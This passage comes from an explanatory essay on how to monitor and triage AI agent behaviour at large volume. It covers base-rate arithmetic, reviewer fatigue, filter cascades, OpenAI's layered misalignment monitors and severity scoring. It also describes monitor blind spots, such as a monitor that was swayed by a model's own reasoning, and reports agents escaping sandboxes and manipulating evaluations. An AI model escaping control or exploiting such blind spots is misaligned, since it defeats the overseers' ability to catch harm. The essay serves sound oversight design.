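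The method assumes that the deployed model will receive the same mix of queries as the test, but users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails. The fitted line depends on only ten scores, so it can vary by chance from sample to sample, and a small test may not include the kind of query that is most dangerous. Jones and colleagues checked deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas the last row of the example extrapolates to one 10,000 times larger. Someone also has to define the bad behaviour in advance. Because the method scores each query separately, it would miss a danger that arises when agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

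Within those limits, this is some of the better evidence that small signals can predict serious failures in AI. But the small signal here is a slight chance of the serious failure itself, so a developer could not use the method to forecast deleted databases from a count of replies in the wrong language.

### Which small faults carry information

A small fault is most informative when the mechanism behind it could also cause serious harm. Wright describes a proposal by the safety researcher Andrew Hale to draw a separate triangle for each type of event. In each triangle, only some of the near misses at the bottom could have developed into the accident at the top. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that almost all injuries that led to lost working time happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs. Studying these injuries would help prevent a fatal fall but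 would do little to prevent an explosion.

A fault's effects may not show what caused it. An agent that leaves the date out of a calendar request does no harm. But if the same agent leaves the date out of a command to delete all customer records older than a certain date, the database may accept the command and delete everything. The calendar fault is a warning of the database fault if the agent tends to drop dates from any long request, but probably not if the calendar tool just has a confusing form.

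Railways have a similar difficulty with trains that pass a signal at danger. Wright notes that if the track layout makes a collision impossible at that spot, the railway records the event as having no potential for damage, although the driver may have missed the signal for a reason that would be deadly elsewhere. A reviewer of AI anomalies should therefore ask what the same error would have done elsewhere the agent works. Reviewers should use some restraint in answering, as with any rating by potential harm. When railway staff rated the potential consequences of their own reports, they judged a third of the incidents to be potentially fatal.

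The number of remaining barriers also matters. If agents try to delete a live database 50 times a year and the permission check fails in 1% of cases, the company should expect to lose a database about once every two years. A second, independent barrier with the same failure rate would reduce that to about once every 200 years. When only one barrier is left, the company can estimate the danger from the number of blocked attempts and the reliability of that barrier, so every blocked attempt is useful evidence.

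By contrast, a reply in the wrong language or a duplicate booking usually reveals little about serious failures, however often it happens. These faults may annoy customers and be worth fixing for that reason. But logs seldom show why an agent did something, so a reviewer who dismisses a fault as trivial is usually guessing at its cause. To check the guess, somebody has to investigate at least a few faults of each kind, including some that look harmless.

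## At what volume does reviewing everything stop making sense?

Most companies can investigate a few faults of each kind. Reading every flag takes far more work, and on the invented service it fails in three ways. The company would need more readers than it could easily hire. Even with enough readers, almost every flag would turn out to be wrong, and readers who rarely find a serious problem would start to miss the ones that are there.

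### How many readers it takes

Suppose a reader needs 10 minutes to open a flagged run, follow what the agent did and decide whether it was serious. The 10,010 flags that arrive each day would take about 1,668 hours to review. One reader can review 48 flags in eight hours, so the service would need 209 readers on duty every day. If each works five days a week, the company would have to employ about 292, before allowing for holidays, breaks and training.

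| Runs per day | Flags per day | Readers on duty | Serious runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1, for under two hours | 1 every 100 days |
| 48,000 | 48 | 1 | 1 every 21 days |
| 1 million | 1,001 | 21 | 1 a day |
| 10 million | 10,010 | 209 | 10 a day |
| 100 million | 100,100 | 2,086 | 100 a day |

One person can therefore read every flag until the service reaches about 48,000 runs a day. That limit depends on how long each flag takes. If each took two minutes instead of ten, 42 readers could handle 10 million runs a day. If three people spent a day investigating each flag, the company would need about 30,000 investigators at that volume.

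Even a slight shortage of readers creates a backlog that grows for as long as flags arrive faster than people read them. With 200 readers, the service would clear 9,600 flags a day and leave 410 unread. After a year, nearly 150,000 flags would be waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue would wait more than two weeks.

Having just enough readers is also risky. The 209 readers can handle 10,032 flags a day, only 22 more than usually arrive. If a faulty update doubled the wrong flags for a day, the readers would need about 15 months to clear the extra 10,000. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google engineers about running large online services, allows far more slack. It reports that dealing properly with one incident takes about six hours, so it limits an on-call engineer to two in a 12-hour shift.

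AI developers have had trouble keeping up too. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found in October that human review of Anthropic's internal monitoring was days behind. That delay may not matter to a researcher studying a fault, but it is far too long to stop an agent mid-task. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

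A company with a backlog is already doing triage, whether or not it has decided to. Reviewers who take the oldest flag first respond late to everything, while those who take the newest first never reach some of the old ones.

### Why almost every flag is wrong

The precision of the monitor, about 0.1%, follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let π be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless runs that the monitor wrongly flags. Then

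precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

For the invented service, this is (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001), or about 0.00099.

Before the monitor reads a run, the odds that it is serious are 1 to 999,999. The monitor flags 99% of serious runs and 0.1% of harmless ones, so it is 990 times as likely to flag a serious run as a harmless one. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by 990, to about 1 to 1,010. That is strong evidence, but serious runs are so rare that a flagged run is still much more likely to be harmless.

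The formula for precision doesn't include the number of runs. A service with 10,000 runs a day and the same rates would also have a precision of 0.1%, but one person could read its ten daily flags in a morning. As traffic grows, each flag is as reliable as before, but there are more false flags to review.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked through this problem for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a system that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from attacks. If a detector caught all the attack records but also flagged one in every 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70% of the attack records, with the same false alarm rate, the share of its alarms that were real would fall only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson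 concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector much more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

His numbers were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies here. Catching all ten serious runs instead of 99% of them would barely change the hypothetical monitor's precision. Halving its wrong flags would double its precision and reduce the number of readers the company needs from 209 to about 105.

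Many "wrong" flags do point to something real. Security analysts surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) said that many of their false alarms were correct matches with an innocent explanation, such as an employee doing something unusual but legitimate. The figure in the title reflects the analysts' impressions rather than a measured rate. Diario TI reports that when a prototype monitor went through about a million coding-agent tasks, Google DeepMind found that most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, with no adversarial intent. Events like these may be worth fixing, but someone has to spend time reading each one to find out what it is.

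### What rarity does to attention

If the company hires all 209 readers, each will come across a serious run about once every 21 working days, after dismissing roughly a thousand flags that were not serious. Psychologists have studied how well people notice targets they rarely see.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures cluttered with overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up looking sooner when tools were rare, which is reasonable once they have learned that most pictures don't contain one.

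At a precision of 0.1%, true positives are rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied such rare targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using records from a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden objects. Players found 92% of the objects that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

Professionals, who have more reason to be careful than players of a phone game, also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

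Some of these misses may be accidental key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave volunteers the same chance in a harder search that resembled baggage screening, but those volunteers still missed many rare targets.

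If the service's readers missed 30% of the serious runs in front of them, they would find about seven a day. At the hit rate from the phone game, they would find fewer than three. With a 30% miss rate, the monitor and readers together would catch 69% of serious runs, although the monitor alone catches 99%. Neither daily figure is a forecast, because people study an agent's run for minutes but glance at a picture for seconds, and the monitor can often indicate which step looked suspicious. In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), a study closer to this kind of work, volunteers handled email and had to spot malicious messages. They too did worse when 1% or 5% of the messages were malicious than when 20% were.

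Researchers have measured how constant alarms affect hospital staff. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses who had been exposed to more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours responded more slowly to the next one. This doesn't prove that the alarms caused the delay, because a busy shift could produce both.

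Repetition seems to make matters worse. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders about their patients' treatment. The clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit, and accepted fewer when more of them were repeats.

One remedy is to make serious cases less rare. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the stream that baggage screeners see, which keeps the screeners alert and shows how many they miss. The AI company could do the same with old serious runs. Adding 100 a day would take about two readers' time, and the company would learn what share of serious runs its readers catch, which it otherwise has no easy way to measure.

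### When a review is worth its cost

Reading an event pays when

*p* × *L* × *q* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the event reveals a serious fault, *L* is the loss that a repair would avoid, *q* is the chance that the review leads to a repair in time, and *c* is the cost of the review.

*L* includes only losses that somebody can still prevent. If an agent has already deleted a database beyond recovery, reviewing its log can only help prevent the next deletion. *q* is easy to forget because companies tend to assume they will fix the faults they find. *q* was close to zero for NASA's reviews of the O-rings.

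Suppose ten minutes of a reader's time costs $10, and half of the serious faults readers find lead to a repair in time. The break-even loss then depends heavily on what the company already knows about the run.

| Which run | Chance that it is serious | Loss at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged run | About 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 |
| A run chosen at random, before screening | 1 in 1 million | $20 million |
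| A run that the monitor did not flag | 1 in 100 million | $2 billion |

The table supports reading flags if a typical serious run reveals a fault that would cost the company more than $20,000. It gives hardly any support to reading unflagged runs in the hope of catching a serious one. (Reading a few of them to estimate how much the monitor misses is a different purpose, with a different value.)

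In practice, a company has a fixed number of readers, and more flagged events pass the test than they can read. It should then rank events by expected benefit per minute of reading instead of by expected benefit alone. For example, reading a long, complicated run in which an agent accessed customer records might have an expected benefit of $1,000 but take 200 minutes, which is $5 a minute. Checking an unusual refund might have an expected benefit of only $80 but take four minutes, which is $20 a minute. In the time it takes to read the run, a reader could check 50 such refunds, with a total expected benefit of $4,000.

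All of this depends on estimates of *p* that are partly guesses. If the company follows the ranking strictly and wrongly guesses that one kind of flag is harmless, nobody will read those flags, so the mistake will go unnoticed.

### The ten-thousandth copy of a known fault

Suppose that agents send the same malformed calendar request 10,000 times a day, and that anyone who studies one copy has a 30% chance of working out the cause. The chance that the cause is first found on the *n*th reading is 0.3 × 0.7^(*n*−1), which is 30% for the first copy, about 1% for the tenth and 0.03% for the twentieth. After 20 readings, somebody will almost certainly have found the cause, and reading the other 9,980 copies would add nothing. If 20 people have failed because the log omits some vital detail, reading more copies won't help either.

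Reviewing the first copy of an anomaly can be worth a lot. If 10,000 malformed requests a day each waste $1 of somebody's time, a repair saves $10,000 a day, so a trivial fault that happens constantly may deserve one review near the top of the list. A sudden increase in later copies may mean that an update has made the fault worse, and copies that continue after a repair show that the repair failed, but a counter can detect both without anyone reading the runs.

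This reasoning assumes that the copies have the same cause. Events that look alike may have different causes, so the company has to decide how similar two events must be before it treats them as one fault.

### If the loss could be catastrophic

Some people will object that the rule breaks down when *L* is enormous. Suppose a serious run reveals a fault that could cost $10 billion. Reading an unflagged run would then have an expected benefit of about $50, five times its cost, so under the rule it would appear worth reading all 10 million runs a day. That would take more than 208,000 readers on duty and cost about $100 million a day.

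The $10 figure is wrong because it counts only what the company pays a reader for ten minutes. While some flags remain unread, reading an unflagged run also means leaving a flagged run unread, and the flagged run is about 100,000 times as likely to be serious. If the company moves one reader from flags to unflagged runs, it misses one serious run every 21 working days and finds one about every 2 million working days. A larger potential loss raises the value of both kinds of reading by the same factor, so flagged runs still come first.

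If the possible loss is that large, the objection does justify hiring more readers and giving priority to the agents that could cause it. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend setting priorities this way, with an agent that checks loan applications monitored more closely than one that summarises meetings. They complain that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors.

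A large possible loss is also a reason to spend money on safeguards other than review. A second barrier in front of the customer database protects it against faults that reviewers haven't found yet. Another option is to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what happens when the company's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company accepts that this will sometimes interrupt harmless work. The policy is practical only if such alarms are rare. The invented service produces about seven flags a minute, so a company that applied the policy to all of them would be pausing something almost constantly.

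### Can AI do the reading?

A more promising reply is that AI models can read the events people don't have time to read. They are much cheaper than human reviewers, they don't get bored like a tired nurse, and a company can run more of them as traffic grows.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring a workload adds roughly 20% to its inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model), and said the share varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much compute monitoring uses overall. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers add much less, about 1%, but OpenAI's system also examines an agent's reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions.

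If a run on the hypothetical service costs 10 cents of computing, machine screening with a 20% overhead adds 2 cents a run, or $200,000 a day. Human review would cost $10 a run, 500 times as much. Many businesses could therefore afford to screen every run by machine but not by hand, though machine screening would still be a large expense at $73 million a year.

Developers reduce the cost of review by using expensive models sparingly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect something, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. An investigative agent then reconstructs suspicious cases, and for sensitive work another automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with evidence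 such as network logs. However, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports that the most advanced training runs and the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes because of the probes' sensitivity and go straight to the more expensive reviewer.

Automated review can also be limited to a sample. Diario TI reports that Anthropic screens a random 0.2% of some of its internal traffic. A serious run in that traffic therefore has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a monitor. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests occurred in this sampled traffic.

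Even OpenAI, which has some of the most capable AI monitors in the world, has to limit how often they interrupt people. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority security alerts at the company typically reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is on. But Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that false alarms prevent the company from keeping paging on around the clock for everything. Only alerts from the most advanced training can page someone at night. Alerts from other work page people during office hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI doesn't routinely send cases from customers' use of its models to its own reviewers, though the system can pause a conversation and customers can arrange to receive alerts.

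A second AI reader would still help the invented service a great deal. Suppose it went through the 10,010 flags and passed on 100, nine of them serious. Three people could read those in a day, with time to spare, and the precision would be 9%, about the same as for the face-recognition alarms that Dietterich described. But the second reader would also dismiss 0.9 serious runs a day, or nearly 330 a year. The company could reduce that number by having the second reader pass on more flags, but it would then need more people to review them.

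That estimate is optimistic if the two AI systems make the same mistakes. Both may miss the same bad run, especially if they read the same plausible explanation for it. METR found an example in an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Diario TI reports that a monitor that could see the model's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions, while a monitor that could not see it flagged around 50%. Seeing the model's justification for its actions apparently made the monitor less likely to flag them. One incident can't establish how common this is, but it is a good reason not to multiply the error rates of two AI readers as if they were independent.

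AI readers therefore remove the limit on how many events a company can screen and raise the limit on how many flags it can sort. Someone still has to handle the cases the AI readers escalate, repair the faults, and check whether the cases they dismissed were harmless.

### Error budgets

Engineers who run large websites stopped examining every failure long ago, and they have a formal way to decide how many to tolerate. *Site Reliability Engineering* describes how a team at Google first sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. The team may release new features, which tend to cause failures, while some of the budget is left. Once failures have used it up, releases stop until reliability recovers.

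*Site Reliability Engineering* argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost any service. Each further improvement costs more than the last, and users can't notice the difference between 99.999% and 100% when their own phones and home networks fail far more often. Developers want to release quickly, while operators want nothing to break. An error budget, which is the amount of failure a service is allowed, settles this disagreement because both groups can use it to check whether the service has room for another risk.

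With a 99.9% target, the invented service could fail on 10,000 runs a day, or 280,000 in four weeks, without anyone having to read them. A sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) requires a written investigation when a single incident causes more than 20% of the failures allowed in four weeks. For this service, that means more than 56,000 failed runs. The team would notice such a fault from a count of failures and investigate it once.

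An error budget works well for faults that do small, limited harm, such as malformed calendar requests. It is dangerous for anything else, because it counts every failure equally. A deleted customer database would use up one run out of 280,000, and a blocked attempt to delete it might count as a success. A company that uses an error budget for its agents therefore needs a separate rule, with a tolerance close to zero, for events that did serious harm or nearly did.

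NASA tolerated small failures too, but it set its limit for O-ring erosion only after the erosion had begun. A team with an error budget sets its limit before the failures happen and agrees then on what it will do if it exceeds the limit. The budget protects a service only as long as managers enforce the freeze on releases, and they can still waive it, as NASA's managers waived their launch constraint.

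## How do filters and severity scores choose what people read?

A company that tolerates trivial faults within an error budget still has to find the few runs that a person should read. It can pass every run through a series of filters, each costing more to run than the one before, until few enough remain for its staff to read. It can also score the flagged runs by how much harm they could do, so that people start with the worst. Both methods greatly reduce the reading, but staff may never see a serious run that is filtered out or scored too low.

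### How a cascade works

Engineers call such a series of filters a cascade. Suppose the invented service's monitor consists of a cheap filter and an AI reviewer, and the company adds an investigating agent between the monitor and its staff. A run can then go through four stages:

1. The filter checks all 10 million runs. Engineers have set it to react to anything slightly suspicious, so it flags 99.5% of the serious runs and 2% of the harmless ones.
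2. The AI reviewer, a language model, reads the 200,010 runs that the filter flagged. It keeps 99.5% of the serious runs and 5% of the harmless ones, which leaves the usual 10,010 flags.
3. The investigating agent gathers more evidence about each flagged run, for example by checking whether the user had asked for the action. Like the second AI reader in the earlier example, it passes on 100 runs, nine of them serious.
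4. People read those 100 runs and recognise 90% of the serious ones.

| Stage | Runs it examines | Serious runs among them | Serious runs it loses | Cost per run | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.05 | $0.0005 | $5,000 |
| AI reviewer | 200,010 | 9.95 | 0.05 | $0.02 | $4,000 |
| Investigating agent | 10,010 | 9.9 | 0.9 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| People | 100 | 9 | 0.9 | $10 | $1,000 |

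(These are rounded daily averages.)

No stage can recover a serious run that an earlier stage dropped. The recall of the whole cascade is therefore the product of the recalls of its stages, each measured on the serious runs that reach it:

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄ = 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.909 × 0.9 ≈ 0.81

The company finds 8.1 of its 10 serious runs a day, even though no stage misses more than a tenth of those that reach it. Losses build up quickly in a longer cascade, so five stages that each caught 95% of the serious runs reaching them would together catch only 77%.

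Costs build up much more slowly, because the expensive stages handle only what is left. If *c* is the cost of examining a run at a given stage and *s* is the share of runs that the stage passes on, the average cost per run is

*c*₁ + *s*₁*c*₂ + *s*₁*s*₂*c*₃ + *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃*c*₄

For this service, that comes to about 0.15 cents a run, or $15,000 a day. Running the AI reviewer on all 10 million runs would cost $200,000 a day, and running the investigating agent on all of them would cost $5 million. A person's time is the most expensive item in the table per run, but it adds only $1,000 a day because a person reviews one run in 100,000.

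### Which stage to loosen

Engineers can usually make a stage catch more serious runs by letting it pass more harmless ones. In this example, the investigating agent seems a better place to start than the filter, even though nobody normally looks at the runs the filter drops. The agent loses nearly 330 serious runs a year, compared with about 18 for the filter.

Suppose the filter could catch 99.9% of the serious runs if it flagged 4% of the harmless ones instead of 2%. Every later stage would have about twice as much work, which would cost about $9,900 more a day. The company would find about 12 more serious runs a year, at a cost of about $300,000 for each additional run.

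The investigating agent could instead pass on 300 runs a day, including 9.6 serious ones. People would have to read 200 more runs a day, at an extra cost of $2,000, and would find nearly 200 more serious runs a year, at about $3,700 for each additional one. This assumes that people stay as alert when 3% of the runs they read are serious as when 9% are, which may be optimistic.

A real company could only guess at some of these figures, and it may overestimate how well the later stages dismiss false alarms. An AI reviewer tested on ordinary runs may hardly ever flag a harmless one. In the cascade, though, it receives only runs that were unusual enough to trigger the filter, and the same oddities will make many of the harmless ones harder to dismiss. Engineers therefore have to measure each stage on the runs that reach it.

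### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's monitoring system, as the company described it on 29 October 2026, is a real cascade of this kind, with activation probes as the filter. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many possible risks as they can, even if that causes false alarms.

The AI reviewer in the next layer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. According to Diario TI, it has the same context the agent had when it acted, which matters because the same command can be routine in one task and a violation in another. In the most advanced training runs and in internal use of Codex, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checking this activity at least every 30 minutes.

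If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the investigative agent can learn what an evaluation was for, read the suspect agent's full history, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. This can clear the suspect agent, which may, for example, have broken into a server only because a cybersecurity test required it.

OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The security investigator looks for cases in which someone may need to step in, such as an agent that has escaped its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that deserves further research even if it poses no immediate danger. A single ranking would serve these two purposes badly. For example, a blocked attempt to delete a customer database is no longer an emergency but is still worth studying as a near miss.

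In the final layer, the security investigator decides whether to alert a person, using evidence from outside the transcript, including earlier incidents. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases, so they may find patterns that aren't visible in any single report.

OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. On the invented service, 5% of the cleared runs would be about 490,000 a day. Reviewing them would cost $9,800, more than twice as much as reviewing everything the filter flagged.

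If the filter really caught 99.5% of serious runs, this sample would contain a serious run only about once every 400 days. But if agents began to misbehave four times a day in a new way that the filter could not detect, the sample would contain one of those runs about every five days, giving the company a chance to discover the gap. The sample is therefore useful for checking the filter, even though it is a poor way to catch individual runs.

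OpenAI also sets some priorities before an agent acts, by choosing which models and workloads to monitor. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers all internal Codex traffic. It also covers every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. For other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covers most workloads. Outside Codex, even a serious mistake by a less capable model may never enter the cascade.

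OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems. It advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

Outsiders can't work out the recall of the whole system, because OpenAI has not published detection rates for its layers. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI admits it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, but one known attack can't establish a detection rate.

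### Scoring severity

A cascade reduces the number of runs that people have to read, but it doesn't rank the ones that remain. A company can rank them with severity scores. One long-established way to produce these scores is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers developed for industries such as aerospace, car-making and medical devices. They list the ways a part or process could fail and, in the usual version, rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

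Multiplying the ratings can produce absurd results. Suppose an attempt to delete a customer database gets a 10 for severity, a 1 for frequency and a 4 for difficulty of detection, while a reply in the wrong language gets a 2, a 10 and a 2. Both have a risk priority number of 40, so a reviewer relying on it would consider them equally urgent. The ratings only put failures in order, so a severity of 10 doesn't mean five times as much harm as a severity of 2. Losing the database might easily do a million times as much harm as a reply in the wrong language.

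A company can avoid this by using severity alone to decide whether a person must look at a failure. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from FMEA with four severity levels from a US military safety standard, and gives each level its own response.

| Level | What the failure does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Undermines the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
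| L2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses important findings | A person reviews the results before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Produces worse but usable results | Staff check a sample from time to time |
| L4, negligible | Has hardly any effect | Software handles it, or staff defer it |

The full method also considers how likely a failure is to recur and how far its effects spread. Unlike the usual version of FMEA, it doesn't separately rate how hard a failure is to detect. This omission matters for AI agents because their worst faults often produce no error message.

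### A trial on simulated audits

Boston and colleagues tested their method on an AI system that helps auditors look for debts missing from a company's accounts. The work involves comparing invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements. They generated documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 companies, they made one clean set and one with a planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence. For the other 20, they made only a clean set. Each set was one run, making 220 runs in total.

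The system had two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents with one another received nothing to compare. Eight monitors, all based on fixed rules or statistics, produced 10,453 findings about the system's behavior. The triage software sent the 243 findings rated L2 to people and left the 10,210 rated L3 to automated tracking, with no human review. Boston and colleagues present this as a 43-fold reduction in the number of findings analysts have to examine.

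A single monitor produced 220 of the 243 findings that reached people, all copies of the same false alarm. It fired once in every run because the test software had counted hidden files as documents, so half of the expected documents seemed to be missing. Boston and colleagues disclose this and point out that without that monitor, the reduction would be 445-fold and people would have only 23 findings to read.

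The researchers assigned a severity level to each monitor in advance, and all of its findings received that level, whatever had happened in the run. One monitor, which checked whether the data the system extracted had a basis in the document, produced 10,057 findings at L3. If the researchers had put it at L2, people would have received 10,300 findings instead of 243.

L2 would have been a reasonable choice. Those 10,057 findings arose because the system treated every document as an invoice, which helped make runs with planted errors indistinguishable from clean ones. The system reported no errors in any run. Such results are hard to call usable, and the paper's own definition of L2 includes "misses significant findings".

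The software had therefore put one of the most important faults among the findings that nobody had to read. An engineer who looked at the totals would probably have noticed it, because the monitor fired about 46 times in every run. But someone who read only the findings the software passed on would have learned much more about the hidden files than about this fault.

The 23 remaining findings came from a monitor that compares runs with one another. For each run it calculates

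*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

where *x* is how completely the system extracted the data in that run, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation for all the other runs. It leaves out the run under examination so that an extreme value can't distort the standard for judging it. The monitor flags a run if *z* is below −2.

If the values follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of runs will fall below that limit even when nothing is wrong. That would be about five of the 220 runs, so 23 is more than expected by chance. On the invented service, the same limit would produce about 230,000 flags a day from one measurement.

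Comparing runs also can't reveal a fault that affects all of them equally, because the fault becomes part of the average. The invoice problem was present in every run, and a monitor with a fixed rule detected it.

The trial measured how much the scores reduce reading, but not whether they identify the right cases. Discarding 98% of the findings at random would have reduced reading about as much. Testing the scores' accuracy would require a system in which the planted errors leave some trace, which Boston and colleagues expect only after engineers repair the defects. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a company in this field, which is another reason to want an independent test on a working system.

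### When the ranking is wrong

At high volume, people can't assign all the severity scores, so a company may use an AI model instead. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested a small model on this and other security work. The model has a fast mode, which picks an answer from a list, and a slow mode, which writes its answer out. The two can also form a cascade, in which the slow mode handles only cases that the fast mode answers with low confidence. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which developed the model.

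| Task | Measure | Fast mode | Slow mode | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting phishing | Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 60.1% | 92.9% |
| Finding weaknesses in Java code | Balanced accuracy | 84.1% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Rating the severity of security findings | Accuracy | 44.4% | 81.9% | 79.2% |
| Finding the labelled groups in a queue of security alerts | Recall | 6.0% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on harmless ones.)

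On Java code, the cascade beat both modes and took about half as long as the slow one. When rating severity, it was also about twice as fast as the slow mode, but slightly less accurate. Even two much larger models from the same company rated only 86.1% of the findings correctly.

On the invented service, an AI model that rated flagged runs with 81.9% accuracy would give about 1.8 of the 9.9 serious runs the wrong severity each day. Rating a serious run too low would be worse than rating it too high, because it could mean that nobody reads the run.

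The most discouraging result came from the alert queue, where Mayoral-Vilches's model found only about 6% of the labelled groups of alerts and the larger models found only 7.8%. A company that had tested the model only on phishing would have had no reason to expect this. A company should test a trained model on a queue like its own before relying on it to rank alerts. It should also compare the results with a crude rule, such as sorting alerts by how often they occur, because the model may do worse.

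Using a model's confidence to decide what to check can miss confident mistakes. In the CTO cascade, for example, an answer goes to the slow mode only if the fast mode is unsure. The Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares sounded confident, so a reviewer looking for hesitant answers would have passed over it.

A filter that selects only low-confidence answers for review can miss most of a model's mistakes, even if the model's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 10 million questions a day, 9.9 million with 99% confidence and 100,000 with 60% confidence, and is right exactly that often. It then makes 99,000 high-confidence mistakes and 40,000 low-confidence ones. A company that checked every low-confidence answer would find the 40,000 and miss the 99,000, which is 71% of the total.

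Checking the hesitant answers first is still efficient, because each is 40 times as likely to be wrong as a confident one. But a company that has checked them all can't assume it has found most of the mistakes, and those left in the confident answers may do more harm because customers have less reason to doubt them. The company could set aside part of its review budget for confident answers on subjects where a mistake is expensive, such as refunds or legal deadlines, and rank those answers by the harm they would do if wrong.

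## When can one review stand for thousands of similar events?

A severity score still treats each flag as a separate case, although many of the invented service's 10,010 daily flags probably come from a few faults. If the company groups the repeated flags, its staff can review each group instead of each flag. One review can then stand for thousands of flags, provided they share a cause and the same repair would stop them all. Microsoft began sorting crash reports this way in 1999.

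### How Microsoft sorts crash reports

Microsoft's programmers had tried to triage crash reports from Windows and Office one at a time, but by the late 1990s tens of millions of computers were producing too many to handle that way. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the replacement, Windows Error Reporting (WER), which by then covered about a billion computers. The paper distinguishes an error, one occasion when a program misbehaves, from a bug, the cause in the code. WER groups errors that probably come from the same bug into a "bucket". Ideally, each bucket would contain all the errors from one bug and no others.

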